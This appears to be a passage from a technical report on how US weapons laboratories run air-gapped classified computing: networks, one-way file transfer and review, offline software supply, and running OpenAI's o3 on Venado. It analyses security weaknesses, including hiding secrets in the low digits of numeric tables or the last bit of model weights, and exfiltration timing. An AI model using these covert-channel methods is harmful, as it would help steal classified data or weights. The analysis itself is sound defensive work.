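A lighter process makes sense for a machine of this size. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report for fiscal year 2025, El Capitan can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution. Writing and reviewing a formal proposal for each small study could easily take longer than the calculation. Time for high-resolution problems is still scarce, because the machine can run only 170 of them a day. One high-resolution problem uses as much of the machine as about 18 standard ones, which is close to the sixteenfold increase in computation needed to double the resolution.

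The machine officially entered classified production in September 2025, six months after its move, although designers had already used it for that year's stockpile assessment.

### The Enterprise Secure Network, its hub and the cloud

DisCom's backbone carries bulk data and images between the laboratories' computing centers. The Enterprise Secure Network (ESN), which also serves the production plants and headquarters, carries much of the other traffic. NNSA describes ESN as the "frontend" network for classified computing. In fiscal year 2023, NNSA raised ESN's speed between the laboratories tenfold, to 10 gigabits a second. It has since added shared computing services that use these connections.

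| System | What it connects | Main use | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCom | Computing centers at the four laboratory sites | Moving large files and images | 100 gigabits/s |
| ESN | Laboratories, plants and NNSA offices | Everyday classified access | 10 gigabits/s between laboratories |
| ESN Hub | Users at many sites with shared services, mainly at Livermore | Joint design work | none |
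| Secret/Restricted Data cloud | Laboratories, plants and other sites | Shared tools, simulation and data analysis | none |

NNSA launched the ESN Hub in fiscal year 2025 as a central place for classified computing, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as its primary data center. The hub is meant to let designers and manufacturers work on the same digital designs, so that each round of changes takes less time. In 2026, Livermore advertised for a full-time, on-site deputy leader to help move the network's older functions into the hub.

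The hub also changes who verifies users' identities. NNSA issues and manages a digital credential that works across sites, and Livermore now accepts it for classified web services, including those for storing code and exchanging messages, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Bulletin 599*. Users still need a Livermore account, but they can log in from their own site's classified network or from a thin client, a simple terminal that displays a desktop running on a central server. Livermore plans to retire its own tokens eventually, which would make access depend more on NNSA's central system.

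In June 2026, NNSA announced that its new cloud was the first authorized to process Secret Restricted Data for the whole enterprise. The cloud, which NNSA set up with Amazon Web Services, gives the laboratories and plants common tools for designing products, running simulations and analyzing data. It will also host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science. The shared authorization should spare each site from reviewing the service from the beginning, though sites still have to control who connects to it.

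NNSA did not announce where the cloud's computers are, how many there are, or whether Amazon employees help run them. It also did not explain whether or how the cloud connects to El Capitan. Sandia National Laboratories' *Information & Security Engineering* describes a separate classified cloud that Sandia is designing for email and collaboration, but how that cloud relates to the Amazon project is also unclear. Outsiders therefore can't identify every path by which a user could reach a supercomputer, which limits how closely they could copy the arrangement.

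### What the links cost in security

Every site that joins the network adds people and equipment that the others have to trust. Rarick (2007), in *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories*, counted more than 3,800 machines on Sandia's classified network, and the number of users had grown by over a fifth in one year. An attacker who took over one of those machines would not automatically get into Livermore's computers, but could look for a ticket to steal, a careless user or a flaw in a login node.

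Relying on another laboratory's login system carries the greater risk. If Livermore relies on Sandia to verify Sandia's users, someone who controls Sandia's login server may be able to impersonate any Sandia user with a Livermore account. A central credential moves much of this risk to NNSA. Cutting off a departing employee everywhere at once should then be easier, but a break-in at the central system could affect every site.

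Faster links also help a thief who is already inside the classified network. At 100 gigabits a second, a terabyte of files could move from one laboratory to another in 80 seconds. The thief would still have to get the files out of the network, but could try from the site with the weakest guards or monitoring. An AI company that linked several isolated sites would face the same problem with its model weights.

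The laboratories try to contain this risk with separate accounts, file permissions and barriers inside each network. For fiscal year 2025, Livermore planned to start rebuilding its classified network to separate critical services better. But the effort to improve remote access works against this separation, since it aims to remove gateways and let people use their local login at distant machines. Each gateway inconveniences users but is also a place to stop an intruder, so convenience and security conflict more directly here than they do with the air gap.

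The laboratories accept the links partly because a separate machine for each laboratory would be expensive. Two more El Capitans would have cost about $1.2 billion at the original price, not counting power and cooling at the other sites. NNSA would also have had two more large machines to secure.

The laboratories would need to exchange secrets even if each had its own machine. Livermore and Los Alamos formally review each other's weapons every year, Sandia designs parts for both, and the plants need the designs to build the weapons. Without a network, couriers would have to carry disks and tapes between sites, and staff would have to number, guard and eventually destroy every copy. Encrypted links are probably safer than constantly moving disks and tapes for organizations that share this much work. A company that could put all its researchers and its cluster on one site would have much less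 reason to accept the added risk of linking sites.

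## Moving files into and out of the classified side

People working on Livermore's classified side need files from outside, such as new versions of programs and measurements from experiments. They also want to use some of their unclassified results on the open side. Livermore moves these files with its File Interchange Service. An inbound file usually crosses an electronic link within 15 minutes, and no reviewer has to approve it. An outbound file normally has to be text, and two trained people read it before an operator carries it across on tape.

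### Sending a file in

A user first needs accounts on at least one open and one classified machine. The application form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), also requires an approved plan for classified access and the signature of a computer coordinator in the user's organization. Permission to send files into the classified side does not expire.

Livermore Computing, which runs the laboratory's computing center, gives these steps:

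1. The user connects to a transfer server on the open side, typically with a PIN and a code from a hardware token, and copies the file into a folder named TO.
2. Within five minutes, the server puts the file in a queue. It sends batches across the link in order of arrival.
3. The file appears in a folder named FROM on the classified side, usually 10 to 15 minutes after the user submitted it.
4. The user logs in there and copies the file to a classified machine. The server deletes unclaimed files after several days.

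The transfer servers refuse connections from outside the laboratory, even through a virtual private network. This is a modest barrier, because a user who is off site can log in to a machine at the laboratory and send the file from there. Livermore Computing's *Quick Start Guide* tells users to have different PINs for the two sides, so that someone who steals one PIN can't use it on the other side.

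Livermore also has an inbound tape service for very large, one-time transfers. Operators usually complete these within four hours, but Livermore Computing has told users that the transfers run only during working hours.

The limits have grown a great deal since the 2000s, when all inbound files went by tape.

| Inbound service | Largest file | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Tape, 2000s | just under 2 gigabytes | 36 gigabytes of disk, shared by all users |
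| One-way link, earlier limits | 10 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes at a time |
| One-way link, current manual | no set limit | 1 terabyte |
| Tape, current manual | no set limit | 3 terabytes |

The first row comes from an old edition of Livermore Computing's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*. At that time, two people had to perform and witness every inbound transfer, presumably because someone carrying tapes between the networks could also carry secrets out. Usually only one operator worked on weekends, so a user who urgently needed a file had to walk to Building 453 and act as the second person.

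### What the one-way link stops

A one-way link usually has only a transmitter at the open end of an optical fiber and only a receiver at the classified end. Even an intruder who takes over the receiving computer can't send data back over the link, whereas a change to an ordinary firewall's software might let data out.

The disadvantage is that the receiver can't confirm that a file has arrived or request a missing piece. It can detect damage by comparing the file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the original contents, but a person then has to resend the file. Livermore's users get an email after an inbound tape transfer but no notice when a file arrives over the link, so they have to log in on the classified side to check for it.

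Such links were once controversial. In the 1990s, the Naval Oceanographic Office connected the unclassified and classified systems at its supercomputing center this way. Computer security staff generally reacted to the idea with "You can't do that!", according to Lovato and Miller in *The Saga of the One-Way Wire*.

The link protects against disclosure, but it doesn't stop malicious code, which is the main inbound risk. Livermore makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and similar hazards. A user can scan a file for known viruses but can't realistically read every line of a large scientific program. Hidden code that gets in can't send secrets back over the link, but it could copy them into a file that somebody later sends to the open side. The next chapter covers how the laboratories handle software packages.

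### Getting a file out

Most users of the classified side have no permission to send anything out. Those who need it must list the kinds of files they want to move, get approval from a division leader or department head, and renew that approval every year.

The approval assigns the user to a pool of derivative classifiers, trained employees who use official guides to decide whether a document is classified. Under the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), each classifier has a written appointment that covers named subjects, such as nuclear weapon design, and loses the authority after two years without retraining. Every classifier in a pool must be able to judge the work of all the users assigned to it.

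Livermore Computing describes the review as follows:

1. The user puts the file in the TO folder on a classified transfer server and tells a classifier from the pool.
2. The classifier moves it to a review area that the user can't reach, then copies it to another classified machine and reads it.
3. A second classifier also reads it.
4. If both judge the file unclassified, the first marks it "pass". Otherwise the classifier marks it "fail", and the server deletes it and overwrites the disk space.
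5. Operators write the approved file to tape and carry the tape to the open side, where the user collects the file.

The last step takes one or two hours, but the review before it has no published time limit. Specialized reviewers handle images and films in a separate process, and classifiers must reject any other file that isn't text. The user needs another review before giving the file to anyone outside the laboratory.

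The review area stops a user from getting a harmless file approved and then swapping in a secret one. The rule on text files helps because a reader can, in principle, see everything in a text file but needs a program to interpret a binary one. Overwriting a rejected file removes any secret in it from the transfer server. The second reader may catch the first one's mistake, and a dishonest classifier would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. In the 2000s, Livermore let each department decide whether to require a second review.

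### What two readers can miss

Even a text file can contain things that a reader doesn't see. Livermore used to provide a review program that warned classifiers about unusual characters and about lines that other lines would cover on the screen. It also identified files that were not really text.

Numbers are a better place to hide a message. Suppose an employee exports a table of 10,000 results and replaces the last four digits of each with part of a coded message. Those digits can hold about 17 kilobytes, or more than five pages of text, and the table would still look normal. Rounding the results before release would remove the message, but the classifiers would have to require it.

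Facts that are harmless separately can also be secret in combination. The Department of Energy requires classifiers to consider this, whether the combination is a few facts or a large collection. But they normally judge only the files they are given. A user could send out one part of a calculation in March and another in June, and different members of the pool might review them.

These weaknesses matter less when few people send files out and the files are short, because the classifiers can then take their time and ask the user about anything odd.

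### Bringing in a trillion-parameter model

AI developers regularly save a model's state during training in one or more files, together called a checkpoint. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Resuming training also requires the optimizer's records, which track how each weight has been changing. With a common training method, the weights and these records together take about 14 bytes per parameter.

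| What the file contains | Size | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Weights and optimizer records | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 3.1 hours |

These times assume the link runs at full speed throughout. Livermore does not publish its link's speed. Moving a terabyte in 15 minutes would require about 9 gigabits a second, so the usual arrival time probably applies to much smaller files.

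The link's 1-terabyte capacity is a more definite obstacle. A user would have to split the weights into at least two loads, then retrieve and delete the first before sending the second. The full checkpoint would need at least 14 loads. Tape could carry the weights in one load, probably within a working day. Under the earlier 20-gigabyte limit, the weights would have needed 100 loads, or 17 to 25 hours of back-to-back transfers.

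Bringing in a model of this size is therefore inconvenient but practical. Los Alamos has already brought OpenAI's weights onto a classified network, as a later chapter describes.

### Why nobody can review the weights

If a user tried to send the same file out, the classifiers would have to reject it because it isn't text. Converting it to text wouldn't help, because 2 terabytes at 3,000 characters a page is about 670 million pages, which would take one person more than 5,000 working years to read at a page a minute. The US military's entire backlog of paper documents awaiting classification work is roughly 140 million pages, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The Pentagon plans to try AI tools on its classification decisions, but those tools are for information that people can read, and a specialist warned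 that they could also make mistakes faster.

The greater difficulty is that a reviewer cannot read the weights as they would a document. What a model has learned about a subject is spread across a huge number of values, and no known method can list everything it has stored.

Models can store a lot of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which a model can reproduce only by memorizing it. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model could hold 450 gigabytes, though the largest model they tested had only 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 250 to 500 gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A laboratory's collection of weapons reports could be small compared with that, and training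 repeatedly on a small collection makes memorization more likely.

A tester can find some memorized material by prompting the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of a Harry Potter novel and got back almost the whole book, though most of the models they tested had not memorized most of the books. They had the books and knew what to look for. A test like theirs can show that a model contains a particular secret, but no number of failed attempts can show that it contains none.

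Sending out only an adapter, a small file of changes to an existing model, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters stored up to 2 bits per parameter, and their true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 100 million parameters could hold 25 megabytes, or about 8,000 pages of text.

### A model trained on secret data

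When a classifier is unsure how to classify material, the Department of Energy tells them to consult the laboratory's classification office and to protect the material at its highest potential level in the meantime. Nobody has a reliable way to determine the classification of a model trained on Secret Restricted Data, so in practice the model would have to stay on a network approved for such data. Similarly, DSS, the Pentagon agency that used to oversee defense contractors' security, had contractors treat everything on a classified system as classified at that system's level. A knowledgeable user had to review any output before it could be treated as having a lower level.

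Guidance written for AI doesn't yet offer a way around this. A notice from the federal office that oversees the classification system (ISOO, 2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems not approved for it. The notice does not cover how to classify a model's weights after training.

The model's answers would also need review before they left the classified side. The Department of Energy lets a classification officer approve a program's printed output in advance if the program produces the same kind of output every time. That could work for a program that always prints the same few harmless quantities, but a language model's answer could contain anything the model has learned.

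The Pentagon's plans seem to avoid the need to export such models. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which it would continue to own. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training would use copies of the models, in a data center cleared for classified projects. The copy would never have to leave the classified side, and the company could keep selling the original outside it.

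Even a model trained only on public data would be hard to release from a classified network, because someone could replace the last bit of every weight with stolen data. This would hide 125 gigabytes in a trillion-parameter model, probably with little effect on its answers, since companies often run models with weights rounded much more coarsely. Repeating the training elsewhere and comparing the results might reveal the change, but it would cost about as much as the original training and require exactly reproducible calculations. A laboratory that wants to publish a model should train it on the open side.

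Researchers can still take what they learned from a model trained on secret data out of the classified side. Two classification reviewers can check a page of conclusions, a short table of error rates or a training program with the secret settings removed.

### Selling a model trained in isolation

An AI company's isolated cluster need not hold government secrets, so the company doesn't have to work out what the weights contain before sending them to its own data centers. Two employees could check that the outgoing file's checksum matches the approved model's, then encrypt the file for one destination. This would stop an employee from substituting another file after approval, but not from hiding data in the model beforehand.

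After the weights leave the isolated cluster, their security depends on the data centers that serve customers. A thief could attack the weakest of those instead. Isolation would still protect a model until its release, and would protect models the company never sells.

The company could instead keep the weights inside and let only questions in and answers out. This would require a permanent outbound connection, with too much traffic for people to read it all. The company could limit the connection's speed to slow the theft of the weights. At 1 megabit a second, a thief would need 185 days to copy out 2 terabytes of weights, or 46 days after rounding each weight to four bits. However, that connection could carry only 125,000 characters of answers a second, enough for about 1,000 people at a time at a comfortable reading speed or somewhat faster. A service for a million simultaneous users would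 need a gigabit a second, at which a thief could copy out the full weights in 4.4 hours.

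## Keeping software current without the internet

El Capitan needs new compilers, security patches and Python packages, but it can't download them from the internet. Livermore brings them in from its unclassified side, and copies over a store of public packages about every weekday. The operating system changes more slowly, mostly because the laboratories want it to be stable.

### Why the laboratories maintain their own Linux

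The laboratories call their version of Linux the Tri-Lab Operating System Stack (TOSS). It began in 2007, when the three laboratories bought ordinary clusters of a common design and wanted one operating system for all of them. According to LLNL, programmers now spend less time adapting codes to each machine, and administrators can work on different clusters without retraining.

TOSS is mostly a commercial product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux. In *The Tri-Lab Operating System Stack on Cray EX Supercomputers*, D'Hooge and Bertsch (2023) call it "RedHat with Sprinkles on top". The additions number about 150 and include drivers for new hardware, job schedulers, and tools for controlling the power of thousands of nodes. Livermore leaves nearly all of Red Hat's own packages unchanged, so Red Hat's engineers deal with most ordinary bugs.

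Livermore also maintains TOSS because its own staff can fix it. Bass (2017) noted in *TOSS* that software support for new hardware sometimes arrives after the hardware does, and that the laboratory needs its own developers to resolve problems quickly. These developers are even more useful on the classified side, where a supplier's engineers usually can't log in.

TOSS also lets the laboratories control what enters their machines. The team records the version of every package in every release and gives each package a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the file. The team also worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which sets security standards for military computers, on a public guide to secure settings for TOSS.

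### Sierra's vendor software and El Capitan's TOSS

NNSA's largest machines used to run their suppliers' system software. LLNL lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux as Sierra's operating system, but IBM supplied the job scheduler and resource manager. LLNL had to adapt its programming tools to this environment, which, according to its *Level-2 Milestone 6459*, took much more work than the early test machines had required.

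Livermore's request for proposals for El Capitan required a machine that could run TOSS. The lab says getting HPE to run it the way Livermore wanted was still a challenge, but that HPE came to see the advantages. Engineers from both organizations installed TOSS on El Capitan's supporting computers at HPE's factory and used it to test them before and after shipping. "We made the choice to be in charge of our own destiny," the lab quotes D'Hooge as saying. El Capitan became the first of NNSA's largest machines to run TOSS, in a version built around Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.

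El Capitan also uses Livermore's own scheduler, Flux, instead of a supplier's. Flux allocates both nodes and the machine's "rabbits", storage units close to the processors. LeGendre and Bertsch report that Flux's developers scaled it to the full machine, for very large jobs and for very large numbers of jobs, and improved its ability to detect faulty hardware and stop sending new work to that hardware.

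Spindle copies start-up files to storage near the nodes. This matters for AI because Python programs often load thousands of small files. LeGendre and Bertsch tested Spindle with Pynamic, a benchmark that imitates a large Python program with many libraries. They ran jobs on up to 4,096 nodes, with Spindle turned off and at three settings. They plotted the run times on a scale from 32 seconds to 34 minutes and marked the range in which file access dominates.

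### From a Red Hat patch to a running machine

LLNL produces a TOSS update every month to fix routine bugs and security flaws. Larger updates come every six to nine months, and a new major version every three to five years. Before each release, staff run a mix of parallel programs, benchmarks and storage tests that start at uncoordinated times, as real users' jobs do.

An update does not have to stop the whole machine. In the system that Bass described, compute nodes restart with the new software when their jobs finish, while people on login nodes get ten minutes' warning. Not every monthly release reached the production machines in 2017.

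With monthly releases, a routine fix waits about two weeks on average for the next release, if flaws turn up at random times, and then waits to be installed. Skipping a release adds another month. Urgent fixes can move faster: Red Hat reports that Livermore can usually patch a "zero-day" (a flaw that attackers may know about before a fix exists) within a day. But Livermore is a Red Hat customer, and Red Hat does not give separate times for classified machines. The one-way link should add little delay, since most files cross it in minutes.

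An isolated machine still needs patches because many people share it. A flaw that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers would let a cleared employee get around the need-to-know limits on files.

The base system is fairly old. Red Hat released version 8 in 2019, version 9 in 2022 and version 10 in 2025. Livermore built its newer TOSS 5 on version 9, but its current guide to PyTorch, a widely used AI library, still directs El Capitan's users to supporting files for TOSS 4. The laboratories keep a major version for years so that users seldom have to recompile their codes, and Red Hat continues to issue security fixes for it. The air gap doesn't explain the system's age, because the open machines in the same guide use the same files.

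The eventual upgrade is disruptive. When Livermore moved many of its systems from TOSS 3 to TOSS 4 in 2023, it warned that nearly all users of those systems would have to change how they worked. New hardware can also force an upgrade. Livermore's Lynx cluster needed TOSS 5, and three months before the cluster entered production, Gonsiorowski told users that the computing center was still investigating the effects.

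### Installing a package on a disconnected machine

Scientific programs also depend on many libraries outside the operating system. Spack, an open-source package manager that began at Livermore, builds these from source code. Its recipe for each package normally gives a web address for the source and a checksum for each version. On a disconnected machine, a user can replace the web addresses with a "mirror", a folder containing the necessary source files.

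The commands below come mainly from Spack's *Mirrors (mirrors.yaml)* and *Bootstrapping*, with simplified folder names. They install libdwarf, a library for reading debugging information.

```
# On the open side
spack env create myenv
spack env activate myenv
spack add libdwarf
spack concretize
spack mirror create -d $HOME/mirror -a
spack bootstrap mirror --binary-packages $HOME/bootstrap

# On the classified side, after the transfer
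spack bootstrap add --trust local-sources $HOME/bootstrap/metadata/sources
spack bootstrap add --trust local-binaries $HOME/bootstrap/metadata/binaries
spack mirror add local_filesystem file://$HOME/mirror
spack env create myenv spack.lock
spack env activate myenv
spack install
```

The `concretize` command works out which other packages libdwarf needs, chooses exact versions and writes them to `spack.lock`. The next command downloads the source files and compares each with its recorded checksum. The "bootstrap" folder contains programs that Spack needs. The user then transfers both folders and the lock file, along with Spack and its recipes. On the classified side, Spack reads the lock file and builds the same versions from the mirror.

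The user should resolve the versions on an open machine with the same processors and operating system, such as Tuolumne. Spack's documentation also shows the opposite order, in which the disconnected machine produces the lock file and a connected one downloads the sources. At Livermore, two classifiers would have to approve that file before it could leave.

Building a large set of packages can take hours, so a user can build them once on the open side and transfer the finished programs in a "build cache". The command `spack buildcache push` creates the cache, and `spack install --use-buildcache only` makes the receiving machine install only from it. According to Spack's *Build Caches*, Spack signs these packages and checks the signatures by default, but users can turn off both. A finished package may also fail to install if the path to its new folder is longer than the original, because programs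 often contain the path to their own files.

Los Alamos has automated much of this. The tool in the lab's *Spack Deployments* creates a folder with a fixed version of Spack, the source files and ready-built programs for one type of machine. The lab recommends always including the source files so that users can rebuild the programs offline.

Getting approval to move code can take longer than any of these steps. In *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs* (Wilke, 2019), a user preparing to demonstrate Spack on a restricted system expected approval to take "a week or a month" for a first mirror and a few hours for a small weekly update. Todd Gamblin of the Spack team suggested keeping the mirror in Git, which records changes to files, to track what had already been transferred.

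### Livermore's daily copy of public packages

Livermore has made this much easier for Python users. Its package store, Nexus, works as follows:

1. A user on the open side asks for a package with `pip`, Python's standard installer.
2. If Nexus has no copy, it downloads one from the public Python Package Index and keeps it.
3. About every weekday morning, Livermore copies everything in Nexus to the classified network.

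The store also handles JavaScript packages and containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. LLNL introduced it to replace an older collection of Python packages that took longer to reach the classified side. A programmer who needs an ordinary package on El Capitan can therefore install it on an open machine and usually find it on the classified side the next working day.

This is convenient, but any user who chooses a public package can cause it to be copied onto a network used for nuclear secrets. LLNL's announcement of the service describes no review or waiting period before packages are copied, though the lab may still scan them at some stage.

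### Testing code in every zone

Livermore runs a separate GitLab server in each of its three main zones. GitLab stores a program's source code and can start tests whenever someone changes it. A small program on a supercomputer, called a runner, then compiles the new code, runs it and reports the result. The three zones also have CDash, a website that displays test results. Developers can therefore get an unclassified part of a code to pass its tests on the open side, then repeat the tests on the classified side with the secret parts included.

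The laboratories have extended this across sites. A Sandia programmer can change a code on Sandia's GitLab server and test it on El Capitan without copying the code to Livermore by hand. The first shared runners were on restricted unclassified machines. LLNL later listed nine machines with runners, three of which were classified (El Capitan, Sierra and Crossroads). Programmers still need an account at the site where the test runs.

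The three laboratories have employed the software company Kitware to work on the system since 2021, according to Kitware's *Upstream to GitLab*. The company has also handled routine maintenance, such as dealing with expired tokens that identify runners to the servers.

Containers can help a test run the same way on different machines. A user can save a container as a single file, transfer it and load it elsewhere. But the software that runs containers also needs maintenance. LLNL removed Singularity, one such tool, from TOSS because of security concerns and technical limitations, and Singularity users had to switch to Podman.

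### Reproducing a classified fault in the open

Running the same software in every zone also helps when a program fails on the classified side. The programmer can note the compiler and library versions, then run an unclassified problem with the same versions on Tuolumne or RZAdams. If the fault appears there too, the programmer can cut the code down to a short example and send it to the supplier. At most, a list of versions and an error message have to leave the classified side, and classification reviewers can read those quickly.

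Livermore wraps HPE's compilers in scripts that correct common mistakes and work around known bugs, which can complicate this search. A script might have caused the fault, or HPE might not be able to reproduce it without the scripts. LeGendre and Bertsch therefore point users who are reproducing bugs to HPE's original tools, which are also available on El Capitan.

The method works poorly when a fault depends on secret input or needs more nodes than Tuolumne has.

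### Why AI libraries are harder

PyTorch shows how quickly AI software changes. In September 2025, Livermore recommended its own build of version 2.8 for El Capitan and warned users to avoid anything before 2.7 because of known bugs. Its current guide recommends the public build of version 2.12, which should save the lab some work. Livermore's ready-made Python installations for machines without accelerators have older versions of PyTorch, 2.4 or 2.7.

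The current guide covers El Capitan, but its main command downloads PyTorch from the project's own website, which El Capitan can't reach. Running the command on an open machine wouldn't normally leave a copy in Nexus, the default source, for the next transfer, because the command specifies the website instead. Classified users have to get the same files another way.

One participant in the Spack discussion pointed out that some packages download more files while they build, or when a user first runs them, and that Spack's mirror does not include those files. Many AI programs similarly download a model's weights when they first need them. On a disconnected machine, such a program fails until somebody finds the missing file and brings it in. This takes time, but it also exposes downloads that would go unnoticed on an ordinary computer.

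Licenses can also interrupt the supply of software. According to Gonsiorowski, Livermore has decided not to renew its license for Anaconda, a popular collection of Python packages, and will block Anaconda's paid download channels across the site from February 2027. Users on both sides will have to find replacements.

The laboratories do not publish the total staff cost of keeping software current. LLNL names three people on the TOSS team but says nearly every group in the computing center contributes. Much of their work would be necessary even without an air gap. The part due to isolation is smaller and consists of duplicate servers, transfers, offline copies of packages, and the time users lose when a file is missing.

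### What checksums and signatures miss

Attackers increasingly target the public packages that other programs depend on. In September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 500 compromised packages. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models.

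If someone on Livermore's open side had installed one of these releases through Nexus before it was removed from the public collection, the next weekday copy could have taken it to the classified side. The air gap would have stopped the code from sending credentials out, but not from doing damage. GitLab's researchers found that a second version of Shai-Hulud, from November 2025, was designed to delete a user's files if it could reach neither GitHub nor npm, as would be the case on a computer behind an air gap.

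Checksums and signatures would not reliably have stopped these attacks, because they show only that a file is the one somebody published.

| Attack | Checksum | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file in the mirror | Detects it, if the checksum comes from elsewhere | Detects it, if the attacker lacks the key |
| Someone steals a developer's account and publishes a new version | Matches the malicious version | May also match, if the attacker can sign |
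| A trusted developer adds hidden code | Matches | Matches |
| Someone takes over the computer that builds the package | The source still matches | Matches the infected program |

Users can weaken the protection that signatures give by trusting keys from the same build cache as the software. Spack has a command that downloads a cache's signing keys and trusts all of them, so anyone who can replace the whole cache could also replace its keys. It is safer to get the key separately and add it with `spack gpg trust`. The Spack project keeps its own root key offline so that it can revoke a stolen signing key.

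Keeping packages at fixed versions helps more against a stolen account, because new releases then don't enter automatically. Livermore could also hold new packages for a week before copying them across. The two malicious LiteLLM releases were public for only hours, so a week's delay would probably have kept them out. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes unless staff made exceptions.

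In 2024, a trusted developer hid a backdoor in xz, a common set of compression tools. The backdoor was public for about five weeks before an engineer noticed that logins had become slightly slow, so a one-week wait would not have been enough. It reached test versions of Fedora, the free Linux from which Red Hat develops Red Hat Enterprise Linux, but never reached the commercial product. In that case, an operating system several years behind the latest release was safer.

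## Running AI models inside the classified networks

Cleared staff at the weapons laboratories can use large language models on their classified networks. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3, a commercial model with secret weights, and Livermore runs several models that anyone can download. There is much less public evidence that the laboratories train AI models on these networks.

Inference means using a finished model, such as by asking a chatbot a question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of material, such as one laboratory's reports, and changes its weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights and, for a large model, takes far more computing.

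Fine-tuning a model also takes more memory than running it. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, takes about 140 gigabytes to run at two bytes per parameter, which fits on two accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning all its weights with a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the accelerators also have to hold the optimizer's records and the gradients, which show how each weight should change. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 of those accelerators.

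| Kind of work | Public evidence from the classified side |
|---|---|
| Inference | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, open-weight models at Livermore |
| Fine-tuning | General support for it at Livermore, but no named model |
| Training smaller scientific models | A press report that nuclear test records serve as training data |
| Training a large language model from scratch | No announced case |

### How o3 reached Venado

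OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft and install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share Venado after it moved to the classified network.

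Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with an accelerator. It also has 920 chips with only general-purpose processors. The OpenAI model runs on the Grace Hoppers, but Los Alamos has not announced how many. Venado also runs weapons simulations.

In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. It had released the model to the public a month earlier. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network.

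Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos wrote that it had moved "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before then. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on a less protected network.

Los Alamos said Venado's new subjects included plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using AI to analyze diagnostic data, plan experiments and run its facilities better. Researchers type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with a public chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

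The model can't read every secret at the laboratory. Grider showed Vox's reporter a library of magnetic tapes with nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. On the network, a model receives only the data that its users and connected tools give it.

### Who protects the weights

On Venado, the guards, logins and network controls that protect weapons data also protect OpenAI's weights. A file review like Livermore's would block an attempt to send the weights out, because the reviewers reject files they can't read.

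OpenAI has less control over a model on a closed network than on its own service, where it can monitor how customers use the model and close accounts. On the closed network, it has to rely on the laboratory and its own cleared staff. In its statement, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from researchers with clearances. It did not explain there how it would stop a use it objected to.

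The two organizations have published little about the technical arrangements, so it is unclear who holds any encryption keys, how many administrators can read the files, and what would happen to the weights if the partnership ended. The number of administrators matters because the weights normally have to be unencrypted while an accelerator runs the model. Unless the hardware prevents it, an administrator with full control of the computers running the model could copy them, though getting the copy off the site would be harder.

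Even with these gaps, Venado is the best public precedent for holding an AI company's secret weights on an isolated government network. OpenAI handed over o3, one of its most capable models, within weeks of releasing it, so at least one developer found the protection good enough. But the case isn't evidence that a company could train such a model behind an air gap, because OpenAI had already trained o3 elsewhere.

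### Whether newer models have followed

By December 2026, o3 was almost 20 months old. Newer models may have reached Venado, but the public evidence is ambiguous. To mark one year of the partnership, LANL reported increased use of "super intelligence models" on the machine. The laboratories now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the headline doesn't identify the models.

Livermore's plans from the spring of 2026 still include o3. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a set of slides from the laboratory's computing center, shows o3 in a diagram of tools for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. This is probably the copy on Venado, though the diagram leaves that uncertain.

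Government users could get a much newer model for unclassified work. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to them through a version of ChatGPT approved under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). OpenAI can update that service for everyone at once, but to update Venado, it has to deliver another set of weights and the laboratory has to install them.

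### Livermore's LLamaMe

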